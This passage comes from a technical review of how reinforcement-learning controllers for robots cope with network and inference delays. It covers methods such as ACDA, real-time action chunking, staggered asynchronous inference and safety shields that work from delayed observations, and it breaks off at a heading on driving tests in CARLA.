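Those recordings contain delays of up to 1 s. The researchers nevertheless capped the delay at a few 20 ms steps, because a newer packet almost always overtook any packet that took longer than 80 ms. They conclude that the maximum delay is a design choice. This is reasonable for isolated late packets, but in a burst the newer packets are late too and may not overtake the old one. The tests sampled delays from the recordings instead of replaying them in order, so they would not have reproduced such bursts.

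DCAC did much worse in later comparisons. On HalfCheetah, it scored 861 in Lee and colleagues' test with delays of up to 20 steps, and 1,040 in Wikman and colleagues' test with the library Wi-Fi. However well DCAC learns from the past, it still sends a single action without information about when that action will take effect.

### An action for every arrival time

Wikman and colleagues postpone the final choice until the delay is known. Their agent sends a table of actions, and a small program on the machine, the interaction layer, selects the row that fits the actual delay. One packet travels through the system as follows:

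1. At step 17, the interaction layer measures the state. It sends the state to the agent with the timestamp 17, the contents of the action buffer and the delay of the last packet it used.
2. The agent computes the table. Row 1 is for arrival at step 18, row 2 for step 19 and row 3 for step 20. The first action in each row is for the step of arrival, and the others are for the steps after it, in case nothing newer arrives. The agent returns the table with the same timestamp.
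3. The packet arrives at step 20. Since 20 − 17 = 3, the layer copies row 3 into the action buffer and carries out the first action.
4. No packet arrives at steps 21 and 22, so the layer carries out the second and third actions in the row.
5. The observation from step 22 reports a packet delay of 3 steps and 2 steps without a new packet. The agent can now reconstruct what happened, because 17 + 3 + 2 = 22.

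The layer discards a table if it has already received one based on a newer observation, or if the delay exceeds the number of rows. If the buffer runs out, the layer repeats the last action. All the timing comes from the machine's own clock, so the clock on the agent's computer does not need to be synchronised with it.

The agent still has to decide what to put in each row. The paper's algorithm, ACDA (Actor-Critic with Delay Adaptation), fills row 3 by forecasting the state at step 20. For this it needs the actions that the machine will carry out at steps 17, 18 and 19, which depend on when earlier packets arrive. ACDA assumes that those packets also take 3 steps, so packets 14, 15 and 16 arrive at steps 17, 18 and 19, and the machine carries out the first action in the third row of each. A learned model applies these three actions to the state from step 17, and the policy chooses the action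 using the model's output, which represents the belief about the state at step 20. ACDA fills the other rows the same way, using each row's own delay. For row 1, it assumes that packet 16 took 1 step.

The assumption is exact when the delay is constant and fails when the delay changes. Suppose packets up to number 16 take 1 step to arrive and later ones take 3. Packet 16 arrives at step 17, and nothing arrives at steps 18 and 19. The machine therefore carries out the first three actions in row 1 of packet 16, which may differ from the ones ACDA used for its forecast. Such errors occur when the network switches between good and bad periods, and they end once the delay has settled.

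### How much adapting gained

Wikman and colleagues tested ACDA on five robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator, with 5% noise on the actions. The delays came from two versions of the Gilbert-Elliott model, an M/M/1 queue, and the library and office Wi-Fi recordings. BPQL and VDPO need a constant delay, so they ran with padding. SAC received the state from each observation as it arrived, but not the in-flight actions. The table shows scores with the library Wi-Fi delays, including a later test in which VDPO used much less padding.

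| Task | ACDA | VDPO, padded to 16 steps | BPQL, padded to 16 steps | SAC, no padding | VDPO, padded to 2 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,381 | 2,347 | 2,423 | 168 | 4,133 |
| Humanoid | 5,606 | 1,008 | 939 | 955 | 5,087 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,369 | 4,159 | 3,209 | 3,325 | 8,672 |
| Hopper | 3,203 | 1,797 | 2,825 | 616 | 2,994 |
| Walker2d | 4,425 | 2,696 | 995 | 514 | 4,800 |

ACDA scored highest in 23 of the 25 combinations of task and delay when compared with methods that pad delays to an assumed worst case. The exceptions were Ant with queue delays, where BPQL scored 3,074 and ACDA 2,898, and Hopper with the office Wi-Fi, where both BPQL and VDPO beat ACDA. ACDA's prediction model alone does not explain its advantage, since BPQL with the same model and 16 steps of padding scored 4,135 on HalfCheetah with the library Wi-Fi, about half of ACDA's score.

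The last column shows that excessive padding caused much of the gap. Half of the library packets arrived within 1 step, so padding to 2 steps was usually enough. With that padding, VDPO beat ACDA on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. When every rival could use its best assumed delay, ACDA led in only 15 of the 25 cases. This comparison somewhat favours the rivals, because only the best of each rival's several attempts counted. A designer would also have to find the best assumed delay before deployment, and it could change with the network.

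The averages don't show how much results varied between runs, which matters for safety. On Humanoid, the standard deviation over ten test runs was 17 for ACDA and 854 for VDPO with 2 steps of padding. On Walker2d, it was 80 for ACDA and 765 for VDPO. Both robots can fall, which ends a run early, so VDPO's larger spread probably reflects occasional falls.

The scoring method can also hide failures, because each score is the best average reached at any point in training, apparently by a single trained policy. With 2 steps of padding, VDPO's performance on HalfCheetah collapsed during training under one of the Gilbert-Elliott models, yet its listed score is a respectable 5,625.

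ACDA relies on each delay being similar to the ones just before it. When Wikman and colleagues drew every delay independently from the Wi-Fi distribution in the DCAC study, padded BPQL beat ACDA on three of the five tasks, including HalfCheetah by 4,994 to 3,956. DCAC in its original form also beat ACDA on Humanoid, by 5,095 to 4,016.

Sending a whole table of 32 rows and 32 columns every 15 ms for Humanoid takes about 4.5 megabytes per second, roughly a thousand times as much as sending single actions. Wi-Fi can carry this but Bluetooth cannot, and on a busy link the extra traffic could lengthen the delay. The team's unoptimised code took 68 ms to compute a table for Ant with up to 16 steps of delay, but they estimate that an efficient version would need about 6 ms.

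If computation is too slow, the agent can skip observations and let the machine keep running on the actions already in its buffer. With queue delays, using only every eighth observation hardly changed the score on Walker2d but cut the score on Humanoid from 5,806 to 1,315.

### Observations out of order

An observation that arrives after a newer one can still be useful if the newer one shows only part of the state, as is the case with most sensors. If the newer one showed the complete state, the older one would be useless. Suppose a camera records a person stepping behind a shelf, and that image arrives after newer ones in which the person is out of sight. The late image is then the only evidence that somebody is there, and a controller that keeps only the newest image would discard it.

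Karamzade and colleagues handle such cases with a world model, a network that learns how a compact internal description of the surroundings changes over time. Suppose it is step 10 and the observations from steps 7 and 9 have arrived, but not those from 8 and 10. The method starts from its estimate for step 7, predicts step 8 from the action alone, predicts step 9 and corrects that prediction with the observation from step 9, then predicts step 10. When the observation from step 8 arrives, the method inserts it at that step and recomputes everything after it. It has to store only the estimate from just before the earliest missing observation and whatever has arrived since.

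They tested the method on a simulated robot arm with a camera, in runs of only 50 steps. With delays of about 20 steps, the arm reached its target in every run and pressed a button in 91% of runs. A policy that treated the latest image as current succeeded in 25% and 12% of runs, respectively. A policy that waited for a new image did worse still. Even with delays of at most 5 steps, it never pressed the button, although it always closed a drawer.

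Delays on a real machine seldom match those in training, so Karamzade and colleagues also changed the delays after training. They trained policies on six simulated tasks with delays spread evenly from 0 to 20 steps, then tested them with delays of 0 to 10, 10 to 20, and close to 10. Their method scored much higher with the shorter delays and only slightly lower with the longer ones, while DCAC hardly improved with the shorter delays. They observe that a method has no advantage over padding if it cannot benefit from shorter delays.

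Another version was trained without delay and used the filtering only during testing. With delays of up to 10 steps, it scored about as well as the version trained with delays on Humanoid, but only about half as well on HalfCheetah. The lower score may be acceptable if nobody can predict the delays.

The filtering handles only delays on the path from the sensors to the policy and assumes that actions take effect immediately. It also chains one-step predictions across the gaps, so errors can accumulate, and its computing time grows with the maximum delay.

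### Padding or adapting where safety matters

Adapting to the delay contributes less to a hard safety requirement than one would expect from the scores. The stopping distance has to allow for the largest delay, because the next packet may be the late one. An adaptive controller therefore needs as much free space as a padded one, but it usually responds sooner. With the 8 ms steps of the Wi-Fi recordings, a command that takes effect after 1 step instead of 16 saves 120 ms, or 2.4 m for a car at 20 m/s. This could prevent a collision when an obstacle appears closer than the design assumed, but it does not extend the guarantee.

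Padding makes a guarantee easier to prove. As long as the bound holds, the controller has a complete list of the actions the machine will carry out before the new one, so a safety filter can compute which states the machine may be in when the new action takes effect. With an adaptive scheme, a proof would have to cover every pattern of arrivals the bound allows. ACDA's forecasts are no substitute because they are least reliable when the delay changes.

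Padding can itself be dangerous for machines that have to balance. In the earlier example of a machine that drifts from upright at a rate of 5 per second, a disturbance grows by 4% during a delay of 8 ms. It almost doubles during 128 ms, the 99th percentile in the library, and grows sevenfold during 392 ms, the recorded maximum. Padding imposes the longer delay at every step, while an adaptive controller has that delay only when the network is slow. If a robot cannot survive a disturbance at the padded delay, a proof based on that delay cannot rule out a fall.

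Padding therefore suits robot arms and slow vehicles better than walking robots, because arms and slow vehicles can usually respond late without harm if they keep enough distance. If a machine can stop safely at any moment, a designer could also combine the two approaches by having it hold ordinary commands until they are due but carry out a stop command as soon as it arrives. Neither Lee and colleagues nor Wikman and colleagues tested this combination or counted safety violations.

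## What happens when computing an action takes longer than a control step?

Designers have little control over packet delays on a busy communication network, but their choice of policy determines much of the inference delay. A larger neural network usually chooses better actions but takes longer to compute them. If a policy needs 100 ms to compute each action and the machine applies an action every 20 ms, four out of five control steps pass without a new action, and the machine has to use its fallback in those steps.

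In *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference*, Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues distinguish the loss from inaction, which builds up while the fallback is in control, from the loss from delay, which comes from acting on an old state. For a policy that computes one action after another, the worst-case inaction loss per second is proportional to

1/h − 1/C,

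where h is the control step and C the computing time. This is the number of control steps per second minus the number of decisions per second, here 50 − 10 = 40. The loss persists however long the policy trains. Computing while the machine moves can remove it, but each action still responds to a state that is at least 100 ms old.

### How long large robot models take

π0, an open vision-language-action model with about 3 billion parameters, takes about 100 ms per computation on a consumer graphics card, according to *Learning to Act While Waiting*. Other open models take more than 300 ms. One of them is OpenVLA, for which Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, give 321 ms on a data-centre processor, even in a version that its developers had optimised for speed.

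Newer papers report shorter computation times. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Execution with Autoregressive Policies*, measured about 70 ms for π0 on a fast consumer graphics card. *TurboVLA* (2026) describes a model that runs 32 times per second on the same card. Lv, Du and colleagues (2026), in *RealtimeWAM*, sped up Fast-WAM, a robot model built on a video generator, by a factor of almost 25.

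| Model | Processor | Computing time (ms) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, optimised | A100 (data centre) | 321 | Black and colleagues |
| Fast-WAM | H100 (data centre) | 300 | Lv and colleagues |
| π0 | RTX 4090 (consumer) | 70 | Lee, Park and colleagues |
| TurboVLA | RTX 4090 (consumer) | 31 | *TurboVLA* |
| Fast-WAM, accelerated | H100 (data centre) | 12 | Lv and colleagues |

Fast-WAM starts from random numbers and refines them into actions in ten passes. Lv and colleagues trained it to do this in one pass, which cut the time from 300 to 66 ms. Software changes reduced it further to 12 ms, partly by letting the part that generates actions start before the part that processes images has finished. The average success rate on RoboTwin 2.0, a set of simulated two-armed tasks, fell from 91.5% to 90.8%.

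*Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (January 2026) called computing an action within one control step practically unattainable. The accelerated Fast-WAM now does this for a 20 ms step, but on a processor that few robots carry. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) found that data-centre processors could run π0 about as fast as a camera delivers images, but processors made for robots could not. It also found that computing time grows in proportion to model size, so switching to a larger model can cancel the speed gained from faster software.

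Published computing times are also incomplete. *TurboVLA* starts timing when the images are already in the graphics card's memory. It reports the median of 50 runs after ten warm-up runs, which does not reflect rare slow computations. *FlashVLA* (2026) reports a fall from 53.8 to 22.1 ms per step, but this is average running time, not the delay from image to action. On RoboTwin 2.0, the unaccelerated model's 47.4 ms per step included 36.8 ms for drawing the simulated images and only 8.1 ms for the policy.

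### Pausing or acting meanwhile

Most large robot models compute actions in chunks to avoid a long computation for every action. The version of π0.5 that Black and colleagues used computes 50 actions at a time, enough for one second at 20 ms per action. The robot typically carries out about half of them before it switches to a new chunk. One 100 ms computation then produces the 25 actions the robot carries out, but the image used to compute them is 600 ms old by the time the last one ends.

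With synchronous inference, the robot stops at the end of each chunk and waits for the next. Asynchronous inference starts computing the next chunk while the robot is still carrying out the current one.

Black and colleagues compared pausing with their asynchronous method on six tasks for a two-armed robot, including lighting a candle with a match and plugging in a network cable. They also added artificial delays of 100 and 200 ms. As the delay grew, the amount of work completed per unit of time fell steadily with pauses but did not fall at all with the asynchronous method. The asynchronous robot also progressed faster when they excluded the pauses from the time measured, which they attribute to fewer mistakes and retries.

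Some of these mistakes may come from the pauses themselves, because stopping and starting changes how the robot moves. *VLALagBench* (2026) isolated this effect by comparing pausing with a form of asynchronous inference whose observations were, on average, equally old. The asynchronous form recovered much of the lost success, so the pauses had caused much of the harm. How much harm a pause does depends on the task. Holding still for 0.25 s made little difference in *Homeward*'s simulated tasks. In *SmoothRL* (Gao, Nong and colleagues, 2026), however, a robot tosses objects into a bin, and a pause in mid-swing leaves the arm too little time to regain its speed before the release.

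### Joining one chunk to the next

Asynchronous inference can cause problems where two chunks meet. Suppose the old chunk moves the arm over an obstacle, and the new one, computed from a later image, moves it underneath. Either plan works, but switching between them halfway makes the arm jerk. Averaging the two plans could send it straight into the obstacle. When Black and colleagues tried averaging with 100 ms of added delay, the arm oscillated so strongly that it triggered its protective stop.

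Their own method, real-time chunking, treats the next chunk like a photograph with a missing area. The actions that will run during the computation are the known part, and the policy fills in the rest to match. With chunks of 16 actions, a computation that lasts 4 steps and a new chunk every 5 steps, it works as follows:

1. When 11 actions of the old chunk remain, the computer takes the latest observation and starts on the new chunk. It uses the longest of its recent delays, here 4 steps, as the estimate for this one.
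2. The next 4 old actions will run in any case, so the method pulls the first 4 actions of the new chunk towards them with full weight.
3. The following 7 actions overlap with old ones that the robot can still replace. The method pulls the new actions towards the old ones with a weight that falls from 0.71 to 0.01.
4. The last 5 actions have no counterpart in the old chunk, so the policy chooses them freely.
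5. After 4 steps, the robot switches to the fifth action of the new chunk.

The weight of action i, counted from 0, in the middle part is

W = c(eᶜ − 1)/(e − 1), with c = (H − s − i)/(H − s − d + 1),

where H is the chunk length, s the number of steps between chunks and d the delay. Black and colleagues found that matching only the first d actions was often not enough to keep the policy from changing its plan, especially when d was small.

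The method needs no retraining, but it lengthened the computation for π0.5 from 76 to 97 ms. *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (2025) describes a version that moves this work into training, where the policy learns to continue from the committed actions it is given. VLASH, one of the methods that *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compares, instead trains the policy on an old image and a later state of the robot. The policy then has information about where the arm will be, but not about anything else that has moved.

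All these methods need an estimate of the computing time, which is harder to obtain for autoregressive models because they generate a chunk piece by piece, and some chunks need more pieces than others. Lee, Park and colleagues limited the number of pieces to 20, which keeps the computation to about 302 ms. A precomputed table rules out any piece that would leave the model unable to complete a valid chunk within the limit. This bounds the number of operations, but an overheated or busy processor could still take longer to carry them out.

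Their results also show that faster updates are not always better. On eight tabletop tasks with a real arm, the autoregressive model did about as well as π0.5, which needed only 74 ms. It also beat π0, which failed completely when real-time chunking committed it to only the next 133 ms of actions. Committing π0 to 400 ms avoided complete failure. Lee, Park and colleagues conclude that a policy has to be robust before lower latency helps.

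### Reacting to a sudden event

Suppose a person reaches into the robot's path. The policy cannot respond until the camera has taken another image and the computer has turned it into actions. Let C be the computing time and E the time for which the robot carries out each chunk. A pausing robot takes an image every E + C, so the event waits (E + C)/2 on average for the next image, and then C for the computation. A robot that computes while it moves takes an image every E. The average reaction times are

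pausing: E/2 + 3C/2, asynchronous: E/2 + C.

Asynchronous inference therefore saves only half the computing time, as *FASTER* (2026) points out. Taking images more often saves much more. The table gives the reaction times for C = 100 ms, excluding camera and motor delays. The last column gives the longest time the robot keeps moving without taking the event into account.

| Method | Average reaction (ms) | Longest reaction (ms) | Longest uninformed motion (ms) |
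|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing, chunks of 500 ms | 400 | 700 | 500 |
| Asynchronous, chunks of 500 ms | 350 | 600 | 600 |
| Asynchronous, new chunk every 100 ms | 150 | 200 | 200 |

With 500 ms chunks, the pausing robot reacts to a person later than an asynchronous one, but it spends less time moving before it takes the person into account, because it stands still for part of its reaction time. Switching it to asynchronous inference makes it smoother and faster, but it could then need to stay farther from people unless it updates its chunks more often.

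In *VLALagBench*, frequent updates helped when the computation was short. When computation took 50 ms, a new chunk at every control step raised success in one set-down task from 51.5% to 70.0%. At 200 ms, neither asynchronous method consistently made up for the delay in setting down or grasping objects. Real-time chunking can also slow a reaction, because it draws the new chunk towards a plan that the event may have made wrong.

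A robot can watch for changes so that it reacts faster without constantly replacing its plan. In *React When You Need To* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), an estimator continuously compares the scene with the image used to compute the current chunk. The robot keeps its chunks long if little has changed, and otherwise starts a new computation early. The method succeeded in 95% of attempts on average, 55 percentage points more than the best alternative. The robot still can't respond to a change until the computation finishes, and if the estimator misses the change, that computation doesn't start until the next scheduled image.

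Another approach splits the model into a slow module and a fast one. In *Acting While Understanding* (2026), the slow module interprets the images and the instruction in the background, while the fast module computes an action at every control step from the latest interpretation, the robot's current state and its recent actions. In training, the fast module receives interpretations up to about a second old, so it learns to work with them. It can correct the arm's own motion quickly, but it can't respond to a person who steps into view until the slow module has interpreted an image showing that person. *RAVEL* (2026) addresses this by adding a small image encoder that gives the fast module direct input from the current image.

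A fast reaction helps only if the policy has learned the task. In a test by Lee, Park and colleagues, a robot had to pick up an object from a moving treadmill. Every policy failed at first. After further training on 430 demonstrations, the slow autoregressive model did about as well as the faster ones.

### Several copies at once

Riemer and colleagues shorten the time between decisions by running several copies of the policy. If one computation lasts five control steps, five copies that start one step apart deliver a new action at every step. Each action is still based on an observation that is five steps old when the action takes effect. At 20 ms per step, the average reaction time is 110 ms and the longest is 120 ms, compared with 150 ms and 200 ms for one copy running continuously.

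The copies have to stay evenly spaced in time, or several actions will arrive together and all but one will be wasted. Riemer and colleagues give two ways to do this when computing times vary. In the first, every copy delays its action until the longest computing time so far has passed, which keeps the intervals regular. In the second, copies don't wait once the system has settled. This takes fewer copies, but the intervals vary, which makes learning harder. The number of copies needed grows in proportion to the computing time.

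Tests of this idea used Game Boy and Atari games that kept running at about 60 frames per second. In Tetris, policies with a million parameters or more did no better than random play when a single copy computed one action after another. Staggered copies did much better, even with a billion parameters. The remaining loss depended on how predictable the game was. In Krull, large models still exceeded human scores, but in Boxing, where the opponent moves erratically, they could not keep up.

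These gains required a lot of hardware, since every copy had its own processor core. Several copies on one graphics card would compete for its memory, a problem that Riemer and colleagues leave for later work. The copies also cannot use the augmented state, because when one starts computing, the others have not yet finished choosing the actions that will run in the meantime. The method also does not ensure that successive actions fit together, which hardly matters for the buttons of a games console but could make a robot arm jerk.

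### Letting fresh input skip layers

A designer can also run the network's layers in parallel, like stations on an assembly line, instead of copying the whole network. Each layer starts on the next observation as soon as it has passed on its result. If there are three layers and each takes one control step, the network produces an action every step, but each action responds to an observation that is three steps old because the observation has to pass through every layer. Adding layers can improve the network's choice of actions, but it also lengthens the delay.

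*Handling Delay in Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Anokin, Rishav and colleagues, 2025) adds connections that skip layers. The newest observation reaches the output through a single layer after one step, while older observations pass through two or three. The action therefore combines a rough response to the newest observation with more thorough processing of older ones. The policy can also take its recent actions as input, which restores the Markov property.

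With the score without delay set to 1, these networks averaged 0.79 on four simulated robots, 0.96 on two simple maze tasks and 0.52 on six small arcade games. Hopper's score did not drop, even when each layer took four steps. Ant also did well, but partly because the extra connections raised its score even without delay, from 3,595 to 5,719.

Performance fell most on HalfCheetah. To find out why, Anokin and colleagues trained the network to imitate an expert that scored about 11,000 without delay. The imitating network scored 7,590, close to the 7,892 reached by reinforcement learning. They conclude that the loss occurs because a few layers cannot extract enough from the fresh input, not because of the learning algorithm. This could limit the method's use for sudden events, because one layer may be enough to detect that the robot is tilting but not to recognise a person in an image. The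 tests used networks of at most five layers and assumed that every layer always takes the same time.

### Learning while acting

A policy that continues to learn on the machine also needs time to update its weights. An update usually takes longer than choosing an action, so a computer that alternates between the two falls even further behind. Riemer and colleagues therefore ran the updates in separate processes. In Pokémon, a network with 100 million parameters won battles and caught creatures faster this way than when it alternated between learning and acting. The number of learning processes needed to keep up with the game grew in proportion to the time each update took.

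When acting and learning run in separate processes, the acting copy always uses somewhat old weights. If an update takes 500 ms, the machine makes at least 25 more decisions at 20 ms each before a mistake can change its behaviour. Each learning process also works from weights that the others have since changed. Applying the updates in a fixed order prevents them from overwriting one another. Earlier mathematical work had shown that learning still converges, but this does not limit the mistakes made before it does.

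Like any delay, asynchronous inference can also lead a learning algorithm to credit an outcome to the wrong state. With chunks, some of the chosen actions never run, because their time passes before the chunk is ready or because the next chunk replaces them. An algorithm that ignores this gives part of the credit to actions the robot never took.

### Correcting a large model while it computes

In *Learning to Act While Waiting*, Zhu, Khalil and colleagues address this problem with ARLI (Asynchronous RL with Intermediate Information). It builds on DSRL, a method that leaves a large robot model unchanged and trains a small policy to steer it. Models like π0.5 have a large part that interprets images and instructions and a smaller part, the action expert, that refines random numbers into a chunk of actions. In DSRL, the small policy changes the actions by choosing the starting numbers.

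ARLI's main idea is that the small policy doesn't have to decide until the large part has finished. On the team's two-armed robot, which carried out 60 actions per second, one cycle ran as follows:

1. Ten steps (167 ms) before the next chunk is due, the computer takes an observation and the large part of the model starts to process it. The robot continues with the old chunk.
2. Seven steps (117 ms) before the chunk is due, the computer takes a second observation.
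3. The small policy receives both observations and the ten actions that the robot carries out during the whole computation. From these it chooses the starting numbers.
4. The action expert turns the numbers into a chunk, while real-time chunking keeps it consistent with the actions already under way.
5. The robot skips the first ten actions of the new chunk, whose time has passed, and continues with the eleventh.
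6. The learning algorithm uses the result to improve the small policy. Its records contain the committed actions and the second observation, so it can relate the outcome to the state in which the new chunk began.

The committed actions let the small policy anticipate where the robot will be. The second observation shows whether something unexpected, such as an object slipping, has happened since the first. Anything that happens in the last 117 ms goes undetected until the next cycle.

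The team tested ARLI on plugging a power connector into a box, putting a shoe into a narrow bag, and picking up a bag with both arms and setting it down in a given position. With ARLI, success rose from about 40% to nearly 100% on all three tasks within 100 to 125 training episodes. Standard DSRL, with pauses or with real-time chunking, had difficulty reaching 80% in that many episodes on the connector and two-armed tasks, and took almost twice as long as ARLI to learn the shoe task. These rates are averages over the last ten episodes, so a single failure changes them by ten percentage points.

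A version of ARLI without the second observation did about as well on two of the tasks but never became reliable at placing the bag. In simulation, a small policy that corrected every action using the current state could react faster than ARLI but had lower success rates, apparently because small corrections to each action change the model's behaviour less effectively than new starting numbers do.

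ARLI can use the second observation only if the model has a separate action expert. ARLI also inherits the weaknesses of DSRL, which fails to learn some tasks, and of real-time chunking, which keeps the robot following older plans. The reported results are success rates and speeds, with no count of collisions or excessive forces.

### A fixed time budget

ARLI assumes that the delay is a known number of steps. *SmoothRL*, by Gao and colleagues at the robot maker Astribot, enforces this by allotting exactly 200 ms to every computation, which is 6 actions at the robot's rate of 30 per second. If the computer finishes early, the robot doesn't start the new chunk until the 200 ms have passed.

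Each chunk contains 32 actions, and the budget determines which of them run. The first 6 never run, because the robot is still carrying out the previous chunk. The next 6 run as chosen, and the following chunk replaces the last 20. Without a budget, these boundaries would depend on how long it took to compute this chunk and the following one, so nobody could know them when the policy chooses the chunk.

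The fixed boundaries allow correct credit assignment. The critic receives the 6 actions already under way and the 6 that will follow. The algorithm adjusts the policy only through the 6 new actions, since the policy can no longer change the others. Training uses the same asynchronous schedule as later operation, so the policy learns only under the timing it will have in use.

A fixed time budget makes the robot act on older information. It starts each group of 6 actions 200 ms after the image and finishes it 400 ms after. If a computation took only 120 ms, a system without a fixed budget could act on the result 80 ms sooner. Padding a network delay to its maximum has the same drawback and the same advantage for a safety filter.

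A small network learns to add limited corrections to the actions of a frozen π0.5, so the weight updates take little compute. Human operators stepped in when a failure was imminent, and their actions became training data. The table shows the success rates on three tasks.

| Training episodes | Tossing an object into a bin (18 trials) | Capping a pen (12 trials) | Cutting open a box (10 trials) |
|---|---|---|---|
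| 0 | 39% | 8% | 30% |
| 150 | 72% | 67% | 20% |
| 200 | 83% | 75% | 40% |
| 250 | 94% | 83% | 90% |

The gains are large even for so few trials, but the robot was tested from the same starting positions it trained on. All the tests, including those of the original model, used the same time budget, so they show that learning works under fixed timing but not how much the fixed timing contributed. On the box task, which involves a blade, the robot's successes fell from 3 of 10 trials before training to 2 of 10 after 150 episodes. With so few trials this may be chance, but Gao and colleagues attribute it to exploration, which can make a policy worse before it improves, even while the policy controls a real machine.

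The scheme depends on each computation finishing within the 200 ms. If one takes longer, the new chunk is not ready when the robot needs it. Gao and colleagues warn that the resulting misalignment destabilises the whole loop.

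## How can a shield guarantee safety when its information is old?

A policy trained to handle its delay can still propose a dangerous action, because training mainly improves average results. Engineers can therefore add a safety filter, which checks each proposed action and replaces it if it could lead to a violation. A shield is a safety filter computed in advance from a finite model of the machine and its surroundings. For each situation in the model, the shield lists the actions that still allow the machine to stay safe indefinitely. If the delay has a known maximum, these lists can be computed even though the shield will only receive past states.

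### A game against the surroundings

The lists come from solving a two-player safety game between the machine and its environment, which is everything the machine doesn't control, such as other cars, pedestrians or slipping wheels. The players take turns, and the machine loses if the game ever reaches an unsafe state. Treating the environment as an opponent makes the result hold for anything the model allows the environment to do.

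The computer solves the game backwards. It marks the unsafe states, then marks every state from which the environment can force the machine into a marked one, and repeats this until no more states can be marked. The remaining states form the winning region. In this region, the shield approves every action that keeps the machine inside it however the environment responds. The shield passes on approved actions unchanged and replaces all others, so it intervenes only when an action would leave safety uncertain.

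Suppose the cart from the earlier examples is on a ledge with cliffs at positions 1 and 5, so only positions 2, 3 and 4 are safe. At every step it tries to move left or right, but its wheels may slip and leave it where it was. Without delay, the shield can keep the cart on the ledge forever by approving only "right" at 2, only "left" at 4, and either move at 3.

### One action for every possible state

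With a delay, the shield has the last observed state and the in-flight actions, but no information about how the environment has changed since. Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023) explain in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* that the shield may then approve an action only if that action is safe in every state the machine could have reached. If a pedestrian can walk 1 m per step and the delay is three steps, the shield must allow for every position within 3 m of the last observed one.

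For the cart, a delay of one step gives the following shield.

| Last observed position | Action in flight | Possible positions now | Approved action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | right | 2 or 3 | right |
| 3 | right | 3 or 4 | left |
| 3 | left | 2 or 3 | right |
| 4 | left | 3 or 4 | left |

A two-step delay is too long for the shield to guarantee safety on this ledge. Suppose the last observation showed the cart at 3, and the actions in flight are "right" and then "left". Depending on which moves slip, the cart could now be at 2, 3 or 4. Only "right" is safe at 2 and only "left" is safe at 4, so the shield can't approve either action.

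One more position on the ledge would solve the problem. After a delay of δ steps, the cart could be at any of δ + 1 neighbouring positions. If the ledge has at least δ + 2 positions, at least one end is free, and the cart can safely move towards it. Each additional step of delay therefore requires one more position.

More delay can shrink the set of safe states but never enlarge it. Fränzle, Kröger and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the Existence of Reactive Strategies Resilient to Delay* that a controller that can win a game under one delay can also win it under any shorter delay, because it can hold each observation until the longer delay has passed. A shield built for the maximum delay therefore still works when observations arrive early.

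The shield needs the list of in-flight actions. Without it, a cart last observed at 3 could be anywhere on the three-position ledge after a single step. The doctoral thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) extended the method to shields that remember only the last μ of the δ actions in flight. It proves that such a shield can keep the machine safe from an observed state only if leaving the winning region would take at least δ − μ + 1 steps. With a delay of five steps and a memory of two actions, that minimum is four steps.

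### Computing the shield one delay at a time

Chen, Fränzle and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision and delays are the parents of failure*, proved that a safety game with delay is equivalent to an undelayed game on augmented states. The ordinary backward method would therefore work, but every step of delay multiplies the number of states by the number of actions. *What’s to Come is Still Unsure* introduced a more economical algorithm, which Cano Córdoba and colleagues use:

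1. Solve the game without delay and discard the states outside the winning region.
2. Add one step of delay. For each observed state and list of in-flight actions, find the states that the next observation could show.
3. Approve only the actions that the previous shield, built for one step less, approves in all of those states.
4. If no action is left, go back and forbid the decision that led to this situation. Repeat this until every situation the machine can get into has an approved action.
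5. Discard the states that are no longer safe with any list of in-flight actions, and return to step 2 until the shield covers the maximum delay.

On the three-position ledge, for example, suppose the cart was last observed at 3 with "right" and "left" in flight. The next observation will show it at 3 or 4, with "left" still in flight. The shield for a one-step delay approves only "right" if the cart is at 3 and only "left" if it is at 4. No action is approved in both cases, so step 4 has to forbid the earlier decision to move left.

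The computer also has to find safe actions for the first δ steps, when no observation arrives. The algorithm reduces computation by discarding states early, since a state that is lost at one delay is also lost at every longer delay. In the worst case, computation still grows exponentially with the delay.

Some machines can stay safe under any delay, such as a robot that can remain parked where nothing can reach it. Fränzle and colleagues proved that checking whether a safety game has this property is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input.

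All of this assumes that time passes in discrete steps. Larsen and Zimmermann (2025) proved in *You May Delay, but Time Will Not* that in continuous time, the problem is undecidable if the number of in-flight actions has no limit, so no algorithm can solve every such game. With a limit, an algorithm exists, but its running time is doubly exponential.

Their example is a box on a conveyor belt that spends 8 to 10 s at each station. A piston must push the box off at the fourth station, and the controller has to schedule the push either 13 or 22 s ahead. When the box arrives at the second station, it will reach the piston after 16 to 20 s and leave it after 24 s at the earliest, so it is certain to be there between 20 and 24 s, and a push scheduled 22 s ahead works. If the box may spend as little as 6 s at each station, it could arrive as late as 20 s or leave as early as 18 s, so there is no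 time at which it is certain to be at the piston. Waiting until the box reaches the third station doesn't help, because it is then certain to be at the piston only between 10 and 12 s later, and the shortest possible delay is 13 s.

### Choosing a replacement

When the shield rejects an action, it may have several approved ones to choose from. Cano Córdoba and colleagues compared two ways of choosing. One favours states many steps from danger, and the other favours states that would remain safe under a long delay. The two usually led to the same action in their tests, but the thesis proves that they can disagree, because a state can be arbitrarily far from danger and still be unsafe under a given delay. This can happen, for example, when the environment makes a hidden choice between two paths that later require opposite actions.

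Their first test was a grid world in which a robot collects treasures while a child chases it. The robot can move up to three squares per step, and the child can move one. As the delay rose from zero to three steps, the robot's average score over 2,000 steps fell from 42.5 to 26.8, and the number of interventions rose from 91 to 122. The thesis adds a version in which the robot receives the list of approved actions before it chooses. It scored higher at every delay, although the robot's preferred action was off the list more often.

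### Driving tests in CARLA

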